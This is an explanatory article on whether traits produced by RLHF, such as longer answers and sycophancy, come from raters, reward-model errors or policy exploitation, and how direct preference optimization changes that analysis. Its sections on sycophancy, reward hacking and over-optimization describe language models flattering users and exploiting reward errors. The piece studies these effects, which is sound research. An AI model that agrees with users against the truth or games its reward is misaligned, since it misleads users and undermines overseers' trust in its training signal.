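# Whether the three sources of RLHF traits can be told apart in direct preference optimization

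## What are the three sources of a trait, and how are they told apart when there is a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it late, once the model can already predict text and follow instructions. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. RLHF generally makes models more useful, but it also tends to produce unintended traits, such as longer answers and a greater readiness to agree with a user who is wrong.

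A trait produced by RLHF can come from three sources. The people who judged the answers may have wanted it, the reward model may have learned their preferences wrongly, or the language model may have drifted during training towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. The distinction matters in practice because new instructions for raters will not fix a faulty reward model, and a more accurate reward model will only reproduce a bad preference more accurately.

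Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judgements without a separate reward model. Attributing traits to their sources relies on a reward model, so it helps to know how well attribution works when there is one.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Raters supply preference pairs: a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Most developers turn these pairs into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

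P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by one, the higher-reward answer has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by two, about 88%. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change these chances, so only the differences between rewards matter.

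An explicit reward model is a network that gives each answer such a score. Its trainers fit it by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

Reinforcement learning follows. The language model, which goes by the name of "policy" at this stage, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the high scorers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the usual objective:

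maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical. Beta sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a lower beta lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward.

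Researchers also use best-of-n sampling, a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. They draw n answers from an unchanged model and keep the one with the highest score from the reward model. A larger n means stronger optimization.

### A test for each source

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied this pipeline to a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, using human-labelled question-answering pairs from the WebGPT project. The average answer grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230.

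One possibility is faithful preference, meaning that the raters did prefer longer answers and training passed that preference on to the model. Researchers can check this by showing raters pairs of answers of similar quality but different length. Matching quality is hard because longer answers usually contain more information too. For the same reason, a raw count of how often the longer answer won mixes a preference for length with a preference for content.

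Another source is reward misgeneralization, where the learned reward favours something that raters would not. This can be checked without a policy, by comparing the reward model's choices with the raters' on pairs it never saw in training. If raters split evenly between padded and unpadded answers but the reward model scores the padded version higher nine times out of ten, the fault is already in the reward model.

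The remaining source is policy exploitation, in which optimization moves the policy towards answers that the learned reward overrates. Held-out pairs are poor at detecting this because they resemble the training pairs, while a policy under optimization may write answers unlike any that a rater has judged. Detecting it requires measuring both the learned reward and true quality as the policy moves away from the reference model. Under exploitation, the learned reward keeps rising while quality stalls or drops.

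*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contains probably the cleanest version so far of the two checks that use pairs. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate a single feature (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness), then rewrote them again without it, so that both answers in a pair carried the marks of machine rewriting. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair, and reward models were run on the same pairs. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for list formatting, where both people and reward models tended to favour the list.

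In that experiment, reward models favoured the sycophantic answer at about the same overall rate as people did, but disagreed with the majority on around 40% of the individual pairs. Comparing only the overall rates would have missed this. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the human labels, because people were split nearly evenly on those pairs, which makes the majority vote of three raters close to a coin toss.

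### The gold-reward design

Tracking true quality throughout a training run is expensive because the differences are small, so every checkpoint needs many fresh human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a fixed function in place of human labelers.

Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work. They generated pairs of answers, scored them with the gold model, and always marked the higher scorer as chosen. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model during optimization.

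This design makes it possible to test for exploitation because the gold model can easily score any answer, even the odd ones that appear late in optimization. It also rules out rater quirks, since whatever the gold model rewards counts as good by definition. Any shortfall must therefore come from the proxy and the pressure of optimizing against it.

The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, which is the pattern now called over-optimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score well:

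best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and b is unrelated to the beta of the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/2b for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. A smaller b therefore lets a policy move further before quality starts to fall, and b shrank steadily as the proxies got larger. More preference data also helped, though proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000.

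Surprisingly, raising the KL penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would have, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the reference model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The paper acknowledges that its design misses one kind of error. Real labels can differ from what people actually want, for instance when raters pick an answer that only looks right. A gold model cannot reveal that kind of error, because the design treats its judgments as correct.

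### Length

Singhal and colleagues made what is still the best-known attempt to trace reply length through the whole pipeline, though their 2023 recipe is dated and their models are small by current standards. They used three sets of preference pairs, with labels from human raters (WebGPT), from upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and from a language model prompted to write better and worse replies (RLCD).

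| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of learned reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The labels lean slightly towards longer answers, so there may be some faithful preference here, but only the WebGPT column contains evidence about human raters, and even there nobody held quality constant. Length correlates much more strongly with the learned reward than with the labels, which is the main evidence for reward misgeneralization. Singhal and colleagues examined individual training examples and found that the reward models were unsure about most pairs, and that when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher.

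Balancing the data by length sometimes removed the trait. On Stack, the researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation vanished, and the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's. A simulated judge preferred these answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same balancing barely lowered the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62. Changes to PPO itself, such as tripling the KL penalty, usually made answers shorter than standard PPO's, but not as short as the starting model's. From these results, they conclude that the reward model was the dominant source.

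The case for exploitation is weaker than the table suggests. PPO clearly earned its WebGPT reward by lengthening its answers. But exploitation also requires that quality did not keep up with the reward, and the simulated judge still preferred the PPO answers to the starting model's, 58% to 42%. Training with a reward based only on closeness to a target length did almost as well, at 56%. Either moderate lengthening improves answers or the judge, which is itself built on language models, has a length bias, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge it may.

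Gao and colleagues had already used length to illustrate two different errors. Longer answers might be better throughout the training data but not beyond it, so held-out pairs would not reveal the error, which would appear only once the policy had moved beyond that data. Or length might accompany quality because informative answers happen to be long, and carefully matched pairs would then expose the error before any optimization. The newer matched pairs suggest that the second error is common. Across their five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.12 between the feature and people's choices, and of +0.36 between the feature and a strong reward model's choices.

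### Sycophancy

The evidence is messier for sycophancy, the habit of going along with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first studied the raters' preferences. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, as was truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

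"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the bare corrections gave no reasons and each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Against corrections that explained the mistake, the sycophantic answer usually lost, though it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so some of the reward model's apparent errors are raters' errors that it learned from their judgments.

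Best-of-n sampling against this reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased two forms, including one that best-of-n had reduced. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that it originated in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, outside all three sources.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints from five model families and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained one. Anyone who blames preference training for sycophancy therefore has to specify the behaviour and measure the model just before preference training as well as after.

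There is still little evidence about raters. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and criticize it for not evaluating how people perceive the answers that researchers call sycophantic. Rater choices like those above only partly show this, since a person may choose a flattering answer without noticing the flattery, or in spite of it. Who does the rating may also matter. The crowd-workers in the misconception experiment were not the users who held the false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but have not tested this.

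### How the split fails even with a reward model

Policy exploitation is never a wholly separate cause from reward misgeneralization, because it requires errors in the learned reward. If that reward were right about every answer the policy could write, no amount of optimization would produce a gap between proxy and gold scores. Exploitation occurs when optimization pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, often answers of a kind that the held-out pairs do not cover. The gold-reward experiments fit this reading. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a six-billion-parameter one, the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed, whereas a larger proxy reward model left less error to exploit.

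Faithful preference can also produce a trait stronger than the raters expressed. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealized case in which optimization is exact and the reward model has unlimited data, so it learns the raters' preferences correctly. Sycophancy still grows if answers that agree with the user are over-represented among those with high reward. A mild preference can thus become a strong habit in the policy. The simplest calculation of this effect uses length and comes later.

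Shapira and colleagues' experiment supports the view that optimization contributes to sycophancy. They used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to prompts that contained a user's mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. But they did not ask raters about the same answers, so the higher scores could reflect either a preference that the reward models learned correctly or an error in the models. They also observe that earlier work often leaves it unclear whether the reward, the optimizer or their interaction drives the increase in sycophancy.

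Sometimes a trait also spreads beyond the conditions under which training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a fondness for goblin and gremlin metaphors in the company's models. Engineers compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of datasets. They could identify the source unusually clearly because the reward was a separate signal they could examine. Yet the habit also grew, at nearly the same relative rate, in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward did not apply. This growth came from the policy generalizing, not from an error in the reward for those samples.

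The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the loss of detail in the reward, the force of optimization and the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator as interacting causes. That description seems right, but it is less helpful for deciding what to fix. The three sources are better understood as questions to ask about a pipeline than as shares that add up to 100%. An explicit reward model at least provides something to measure for each question, so only the loss of those measurements should be counted against DPO.

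## What happens to the reward model in DPO?

DPO learns a reward without a separate reward network. It expresses the reward through the language model's probabilities, so fitting the language model to the preference pairs also fits a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives this expression from the standard RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra, and most of what happens to the three sources follows from that derivation.

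### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a prompt x and a reward r, RLHF seeks the policy π with the highest average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). If π can be any distribution over answers, this problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each answer keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best one, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy π as

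β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, at π = π_r.

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning approaches it by trial and error. DPO uses the formula in reverse, taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

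r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels. The chance that a rater prefers one answer to another now depends only on probabilities that language models can compute. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π_r and fit it to the pairs by minimizing the average of

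−log σ( β · log[π_θ(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π_θ(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

This is the loss for training an explicit reward model, with the reward model's score replaced by the implicit reward, β · log(π_θ / π_ref). The implicit reward is positive for answers that have become more likely than under the reference model, and negative for answers that have become less likely.

The gradient of this loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, although in practice both can fall during training. The push is stronger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected answer. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

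Small rewards correspond to large changes in probability. A reward gap of one gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of being preferred. With β = 0.1, producing that gap requires the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Over a 200-token answer, that takes only about a 5% rise in the probability of each token.

The change of variables doesn't limit which preferences the method can express. Adding the same amount to all of a prompt's rewards changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. For any reward, one such shift makes the partition function equal to one, and the shifted reward then has the form β · log(π / π_ref). Any limit comes from the network, which may be unable to represent the required policy π.

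### IPO and SLiC

Identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) are direct alignment algorithms that differ from DPO mainly in the loss function. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats all three as classifiers that predict which answer won. Each method applies a different convex function to the margin m, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

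The last three columns below give the margin that minimizes the average loss on a single pair when the given share of raters prefers the same answer. These values follow from the loss functions by simple calculus.

| Method | Loss | 60% agree | 90% agree | 100% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.41 | 2.20 | no finite value |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

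The loss function affects how strongly the model learns the raters' preference, even when the method makes no errors. SLiC gives a narrow majority the same margin as a near-unanimous one. DPO preserves the strength of the preference, but when raters are unanimous it keeps widening the margin without limit. This is common because a pair with only one label looks unanimous.

One worry behind IPO was that DPO may end up always giving the same answer. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts that IPO's inventors, Azar and colleagues, argued this could happen because removing the reward model also removes a source of regularization. IPO keeps the KL-regularized objective of RLHF but uses a different reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines that reward as an answer's average chance of beating an answer drawn from the reference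 model. It always lies between zero and one, so a unanimous preference can't push it to infinity.

The original SLiC was less similar to DPO than the table shows. *SLiC-HF* (2023) combined a ranking loss with a separate term that kept the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. Liu and colleagues later introduced the version that divides by the reference model's probabilities, and only that version has an implicit reward like DPO's.

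### A policy that is always optimal for its own reward

The policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Substituting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy turns the factor exp(r / β) into π_θ / π_ref. The reference probabilities then cancel, Z(x) equals one, and the formula gives back π_θ.

A DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward at every checkpoint, whether or not training has worked. Before the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero, and the untrained policy is optimal for that constant reward. A model trained on pairs with all the labels reversed would also be optimal for its implicit reward.

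With an explicit reward model, researchers can measure how much of the available reward a policy has captured. PPO may stop well short of the optimum, and Gao and colleagues could track the proxy score as it rose during optimization. In DPO, the policy is always optimal for its implicit reward, so there is no shortfall or progress to measure.

The average implicit reward doesn't help either. Over answers that the policy itself writes, it comes to

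average of β · log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The right-hand side is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. With β = 0.1, a policy at a KL divergence of 20 has an average implicit reward of 2, however good or bad its answers are. In the gold-reward experiments, the proxy's score and the KL divergence were measured separately, so plotting one against the other was informative. The same plot for DPO is always a straight line with slope β, so it can't show changes in quality.

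The average implicit reward over answers written by the reference model is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is zero or negative and falls as the trained model moves away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues' later work on over-optimization uses this to explain why the implicit reward of chosen answers often falls during training. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so those answers resemble the ones it writes. The implicit reward can therefore rise on one set of answers and fall on another, and both changes reflect the trained model's drift from the reference model.

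Comparisons within a pair remain informative. The implicit reward can rank two held-out answers differently from the raters, just as an explicit reward model can, so the main test for reward misgeneralization still works. Researchers can also still have people or a gold model judge the policy's answers at different distances from the reference model. But the test for exploitation also needs a learned reward that keeps rising for reasons other than drift, and DPO doesn't provide one.

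The policy is optimal only for the beta that defines its implicit reward. A researcher can therefore restore a gap between policy and reward by freezing one checkpoint's implicit reward and training a second policy against it with half the beta. The weaker penalty lets the second policy gain reward by moving further from the reference model, and it may well find answers that the frozen reward overrates. This would test the second policy for exploitation, not the DPO model.

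### When DPO and two-stage RLHF give the same policy

If both methods led to the same policy, a trait could hardly have a source in one that it lacked in the other. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that they do under three conditions:

- The reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.
- Both methods reach the exact optimum of their losses.
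- The policy network can represent the best policy.

A large dataset isn't among them. Given the same few patchy pairs, the two methods have the same optimal policies, mistakes included.

A reward model and a policy that share an architecture partly meet the first condition. Developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. But similar networks don't necessarily express exactly the same rewards, and they may generalize differently from the same pairs.

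*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and RLHF remain equivalent even when raters' preferences conflict, provided that DPO's beta equals the coefficient on RLHF's KL penalty. DPO then learns whatever compromise the explicit reward model would have learned from the raters' votes. Tang and colleagues extend the result to IPO and SLiC, as long as the explicit reward model is trained with the matching loss.

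A simplified case from *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows why the policy needs to be sufficiently flexible. Each prompt has two answers that are equally likely under the reference model. In this case, RLHF minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to the ideal policy, and DPO minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. Both divergences can reach zero if the policy can match the ideal. If it can't, RLHF tends to concentrate on some of the good answers, while DPO tends to spread probability to cover them all. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) shows that either method can then come out ahead, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is more limited.

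Exact optimization is the condition I would trust least in practice, because the two methods restrain drift differently.

 RLHF measures the KL divergence on answers that the policy is currently writing. DPO works only with the answers in the dataset. When the policy is still close to the reference model, its loss on a pair is approximately

log 2 − m/2 + m²/8

The middle term lowers the loss as the margin m grows, and the squared term limits that growth. Tang and colleagues identify the squared term as the regularization in DPO, and their expansion of IPO has the same form. But m is a difference between two answers, so it doesn't change if both become a thousand times less likely, even though the lost probability must have gone to other answers. This shared change cancels out of the loss in the same subtraction that removed the partition function.

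In a summarization experiment, Tang and colleagues tracked the squared term and the KL divergence over a range of betas. The two moved together when beta was large, but less closely when beta was small and the policy drifted far from the reference model. Beta therefore controls drift less directly in DPO than in RLHF.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition: the reference model must not favour the rejected answers too strongly. Suppose it makes the rejected answer 1,000 times more likely than the chosen one, the chosen answer's true reward is 0.5 higher, and beta is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the chosen answer's relative odds by e^5, or about 148, which leaves the rejected answer nearly seven times more likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods then have different objectives. Their equations don't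 support that, because with unlimited data the DPO loss reaches its minimum at the same odds. They do show that a strong tendency in the reference model can persist after preference training under either method. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient weakens as the margin grows, so training may stall before the policy favours the chosen answer.

### Three readings of the missing gap

The algebra doesn't settle whether policy exploitation can still occur in DPO. One view is that DPO eliminates it. Standard DPO never samples from the policy during training, so the policy can't search for answers that a reward model overrates. Any unwanted trait would then come from the raters or from faulty generalization, as in an ordinary classifier. If so, accuracy on held-out pairs should track the quality of the policy's own answers, and moving further from the reference model should do no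 harm as long as that accuracy doesn't fall.

An early experiment by Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO was an efficient optimizer on an easy task, but it didn't show that DPO can't over-optimize. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO achieved more true reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward itself. In the same paper, they reported a slight decline in dialogue quality late in training and raised over-optimization as a possible cause.

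The equivalence result is a stronger objection. Where its conditions hold, DPO produces the same policy that a perfect reinforcement learner would find using a reward model trained on the same pairs. If that policy favours answers that the reward model overrates, DPO's policy does too, even though DPO skips the reinforcement learning search.

Another view is that exploitation and misgeneralization have merged into a single error. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, suggested something close to this after an early look at DPO. Because DPO starts from the RLHF objective, he expected the policy to face similar incentives, and he suspected that reward hacking had become implicit instead of going away. He wasn't confident, and suggested an experiment like Gao and colleagues'. Rafailov and colleagues later ran experiments of that kind and found over-optimization, although they call reward hacking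 "not well-defined" for these methods. They also argue that the policy's behaviour out of distribution can't be separated from that of its implicit reward.

On this view, whenever the policy has too much of some trait, the implicit reward should favour that trait, and correcting one should correct the other. But much of this is true by definition. The implicit reward favours vague answers over precise ones exactly when training has made vague answers relatively more likely, so finding the two together is no evidence about the cause. An experiment like the one Gleave suggested is more useful because it could have counted against this view, if quality had not fallen as the policy moved away from the reference model.

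The remaining view keeps a distinction but bases it on where the error occurs. The implicit reward may disagree with the raters on answers like those in the preference data, or the policy may put probability on answers unlike any the raters compared. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. The dataset has two pairs, both comparing A with B, with A preferred in one and B in the other. C never appears. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy does too, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and C 98%.

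This view predicts that the two errors can change independently, so accuracy on held-out pairs could stay level while the policy's own answers get worse. Relabeling the old pairs should mainly reduce errors on the data, whereas collecting pairs from the current policy should reduce errors outside it. Researchers can test these predictions without a separate reward model, which makes this the most useful of the three views, even though the merger is algebraically correct.

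However, error away from the training data differs somewhat from policy exploitation in RLHF. In RLHF, the reward model scores C, and the policy moves towards C if that score is too high. In the DPO example, no preference pair includes C, and C can gain probability simply because A and B have lost it. The boundary between answers near the data and answers away from it is also a matter of degree, since a new answer may resemble the training answers in content but not in length.

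## Does DPO over-optimize, and how can it without a reward model to exploit?

DPO over-optimizes, at least in the small models where researchers have studied the effect. As a policy moves away from its reference model, the quality of its answers usually rises and then falls, much as Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Removing the reward model doesn't prevent this, because the DPO loss barely constrains answers that aren't in any preference pair.

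### Quality against distance

The main evidence comes from experiments that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2024. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to summarize Reddit posts from examples, then trained it on about 92,000 human-labeled pairs of summaries. For each size, they tried DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta, for a total of 63 runs of one epoch (a single pass through the data). They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

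Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a low beta, which lets the policy move far from the reference model, mostly did best after about 25% of the epoch. Their win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. This decline began too early to be the familiar kind of over-fitting, in which a model memorizes repeated examples, because no model had yet seen any pair twice.

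The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. This fits IPO's objective, which aims for a fixed margin. But IPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same beta, so a higher beta might give DPO some of the same advantage.

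Rafailov and colleagues then fitted DPO win rates with the curve Gao and colleagues had used for gold scores in reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The fit therefore confirms that the win rate rises and then falls as the divergence grows, but it gives little evidence about whether DPO and reinforcement learning share a mechanism.

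Length doesn't account for the whole decline. When the researchers added a length penalty while training the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the curve shifted but still turned down. They also found a similar rise and fall for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

The most useful result for attribution is that, under DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs had almost no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because bigger models did better on both measures, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size. The loss didn't predict the win rate any better than accuracy did.

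This suggests that DPO does not eliminate exploitation and that much of the error lies outside the preference data. It also means a developer who watches only validation accuracy may get no warning of the decline.

### What a GPT-4 judge leaves open

People labelled the training pairs in these experiments, but GPT-4 judged the results, so a falling win rate could come from a difference in their preferences. The gold-reward design rules this out because one function both labels the pairs and scores the results. Suppose the raters like detail more than GPT-4 does. Training would first improve the qualities both value, then keep adding detail, and the win rate would rise and then fall even if the raters liked the results throughout. The added detail would then reflect faithful preference.

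Sampling noise is a smaller worry. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a gap between two checkpoints may be due to chance, but a shape that recurs across 63 runs is less likely to be.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same summarization task, but used a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the resulting summaries. This largely removes the difference between labeller and judge. At a beta of 0.01, DPO still over-optimized, and so did most of the variants intended to prevent it. These methods peaked after training on 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse. That decline can't come from the judge using different criteria from the labeller.

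The same paper shows that the choice of judge can change which method looks better. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO with a length penalty beat the dataset's chosen answers 83.9% of the time according to a trained reward model, slightly more often than ordinary DPO. According to GPT-4, the length-penalized version won 58.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

Evidence from larger models is thinner. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have. The decline was milder in their bigger models, and at larger scales it might disappear or only start later in training. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, applied DPO to the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from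 26.0% to 28.4%, while its score on another, MT-Bench, fell from 8.10 to 7.75. But they compared only finished models and didn't measure how quality changed with distance, so the fall could equally reflect a mismatch between the training data and MT-Bench.

### One loss, many policies

The earlier three-answer example, in which C appears in no preference pair, shows what the DPO loss leaves free. With A and B equally likely under the reference model, the loss on a pair that A wins is

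log(1 + (π(B) / π(A))^β)

The formula doesn't include C's probability. The table gives the average loss for four policies with β = 0.1, first when the data contain one vote for each answer, and then when the only pair has A beating B.

| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Loss, one vote each | Loss, A wins the only pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
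| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.5 | 2.31 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.999999 | 2.31 | 0.01 |

When A and B get one vote each, the lowest possible loss is 0.693, and every policy of the form (e, e, 1 − 2e) reaches it. With the single pair, the loss approaches zero as the ratio of B's probability to A's approaches zero, whether A's probability is one half or one in a million.

IPO's fixed margin doesn't solve this, because it sets the ratio of A's and B's probabilities but not their total. With a beta of 0.1, the target is for A to be about 22,000 times as likely as B.

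For the general case, Rafailov and colleagues represent each preference pair as a vector with +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other possible answer. The loss depends on the policy only through the difference in log-probability that each vector picks out between the chosen and rejected answers. Since there are far more possible answers than pairs, many changes to the policy leave the loss unchanged. One such change lowers the probability of both answers in a pair by the same factor and moves the lost probability to answers outside the data.

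Most real datasets look more like the single-pair case, since annotators usually compare any two answers only once. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a policy with one parameter per answer and pairs that never share an answer. In this setting, the DPO loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probability goes to zero and each chosen answer keeps some probability, however little. Beta affects the speed of training but not its end point.

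An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs could also give C any score, so nothing so far is specific to DPO. The two methods differ in what limits the damage and in whether training drifts towards C.

### Why training drifts towards unseen answers

Training doesn't necessarily find a bad solution just because one exists. If a policy stored a separate score for each answer, gradient descent on "A beats B" would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. If all three scores started equal, C would lose probability to A. If there were instead one vote for A over B and one for B over A, the average gradient would be zero at the start, and the scores wouldn't change.

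A language model uses the same parameters for all answers instead of storing a separate score for each, so a change that separates A from B also affects answers that resemble either of them. Fisch and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using a toy policy that draws each word independently. Say its vocabulary is four equally likely words, the chosen answer is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the cat ran". "The" and "cat" appear in both, so training only pushes "sat" up and "ran" down. The chosen answer's probability rises at first, from 1.6% to 2.2%, but "sat" soon takes probability from "the" and "cat" as well. By the time "sat" has a 78% chance at each position, the chosen answer has dropped to 0.9%, and "sat sat sat", which no rater saw, has climbed from 1.6% to 47%.

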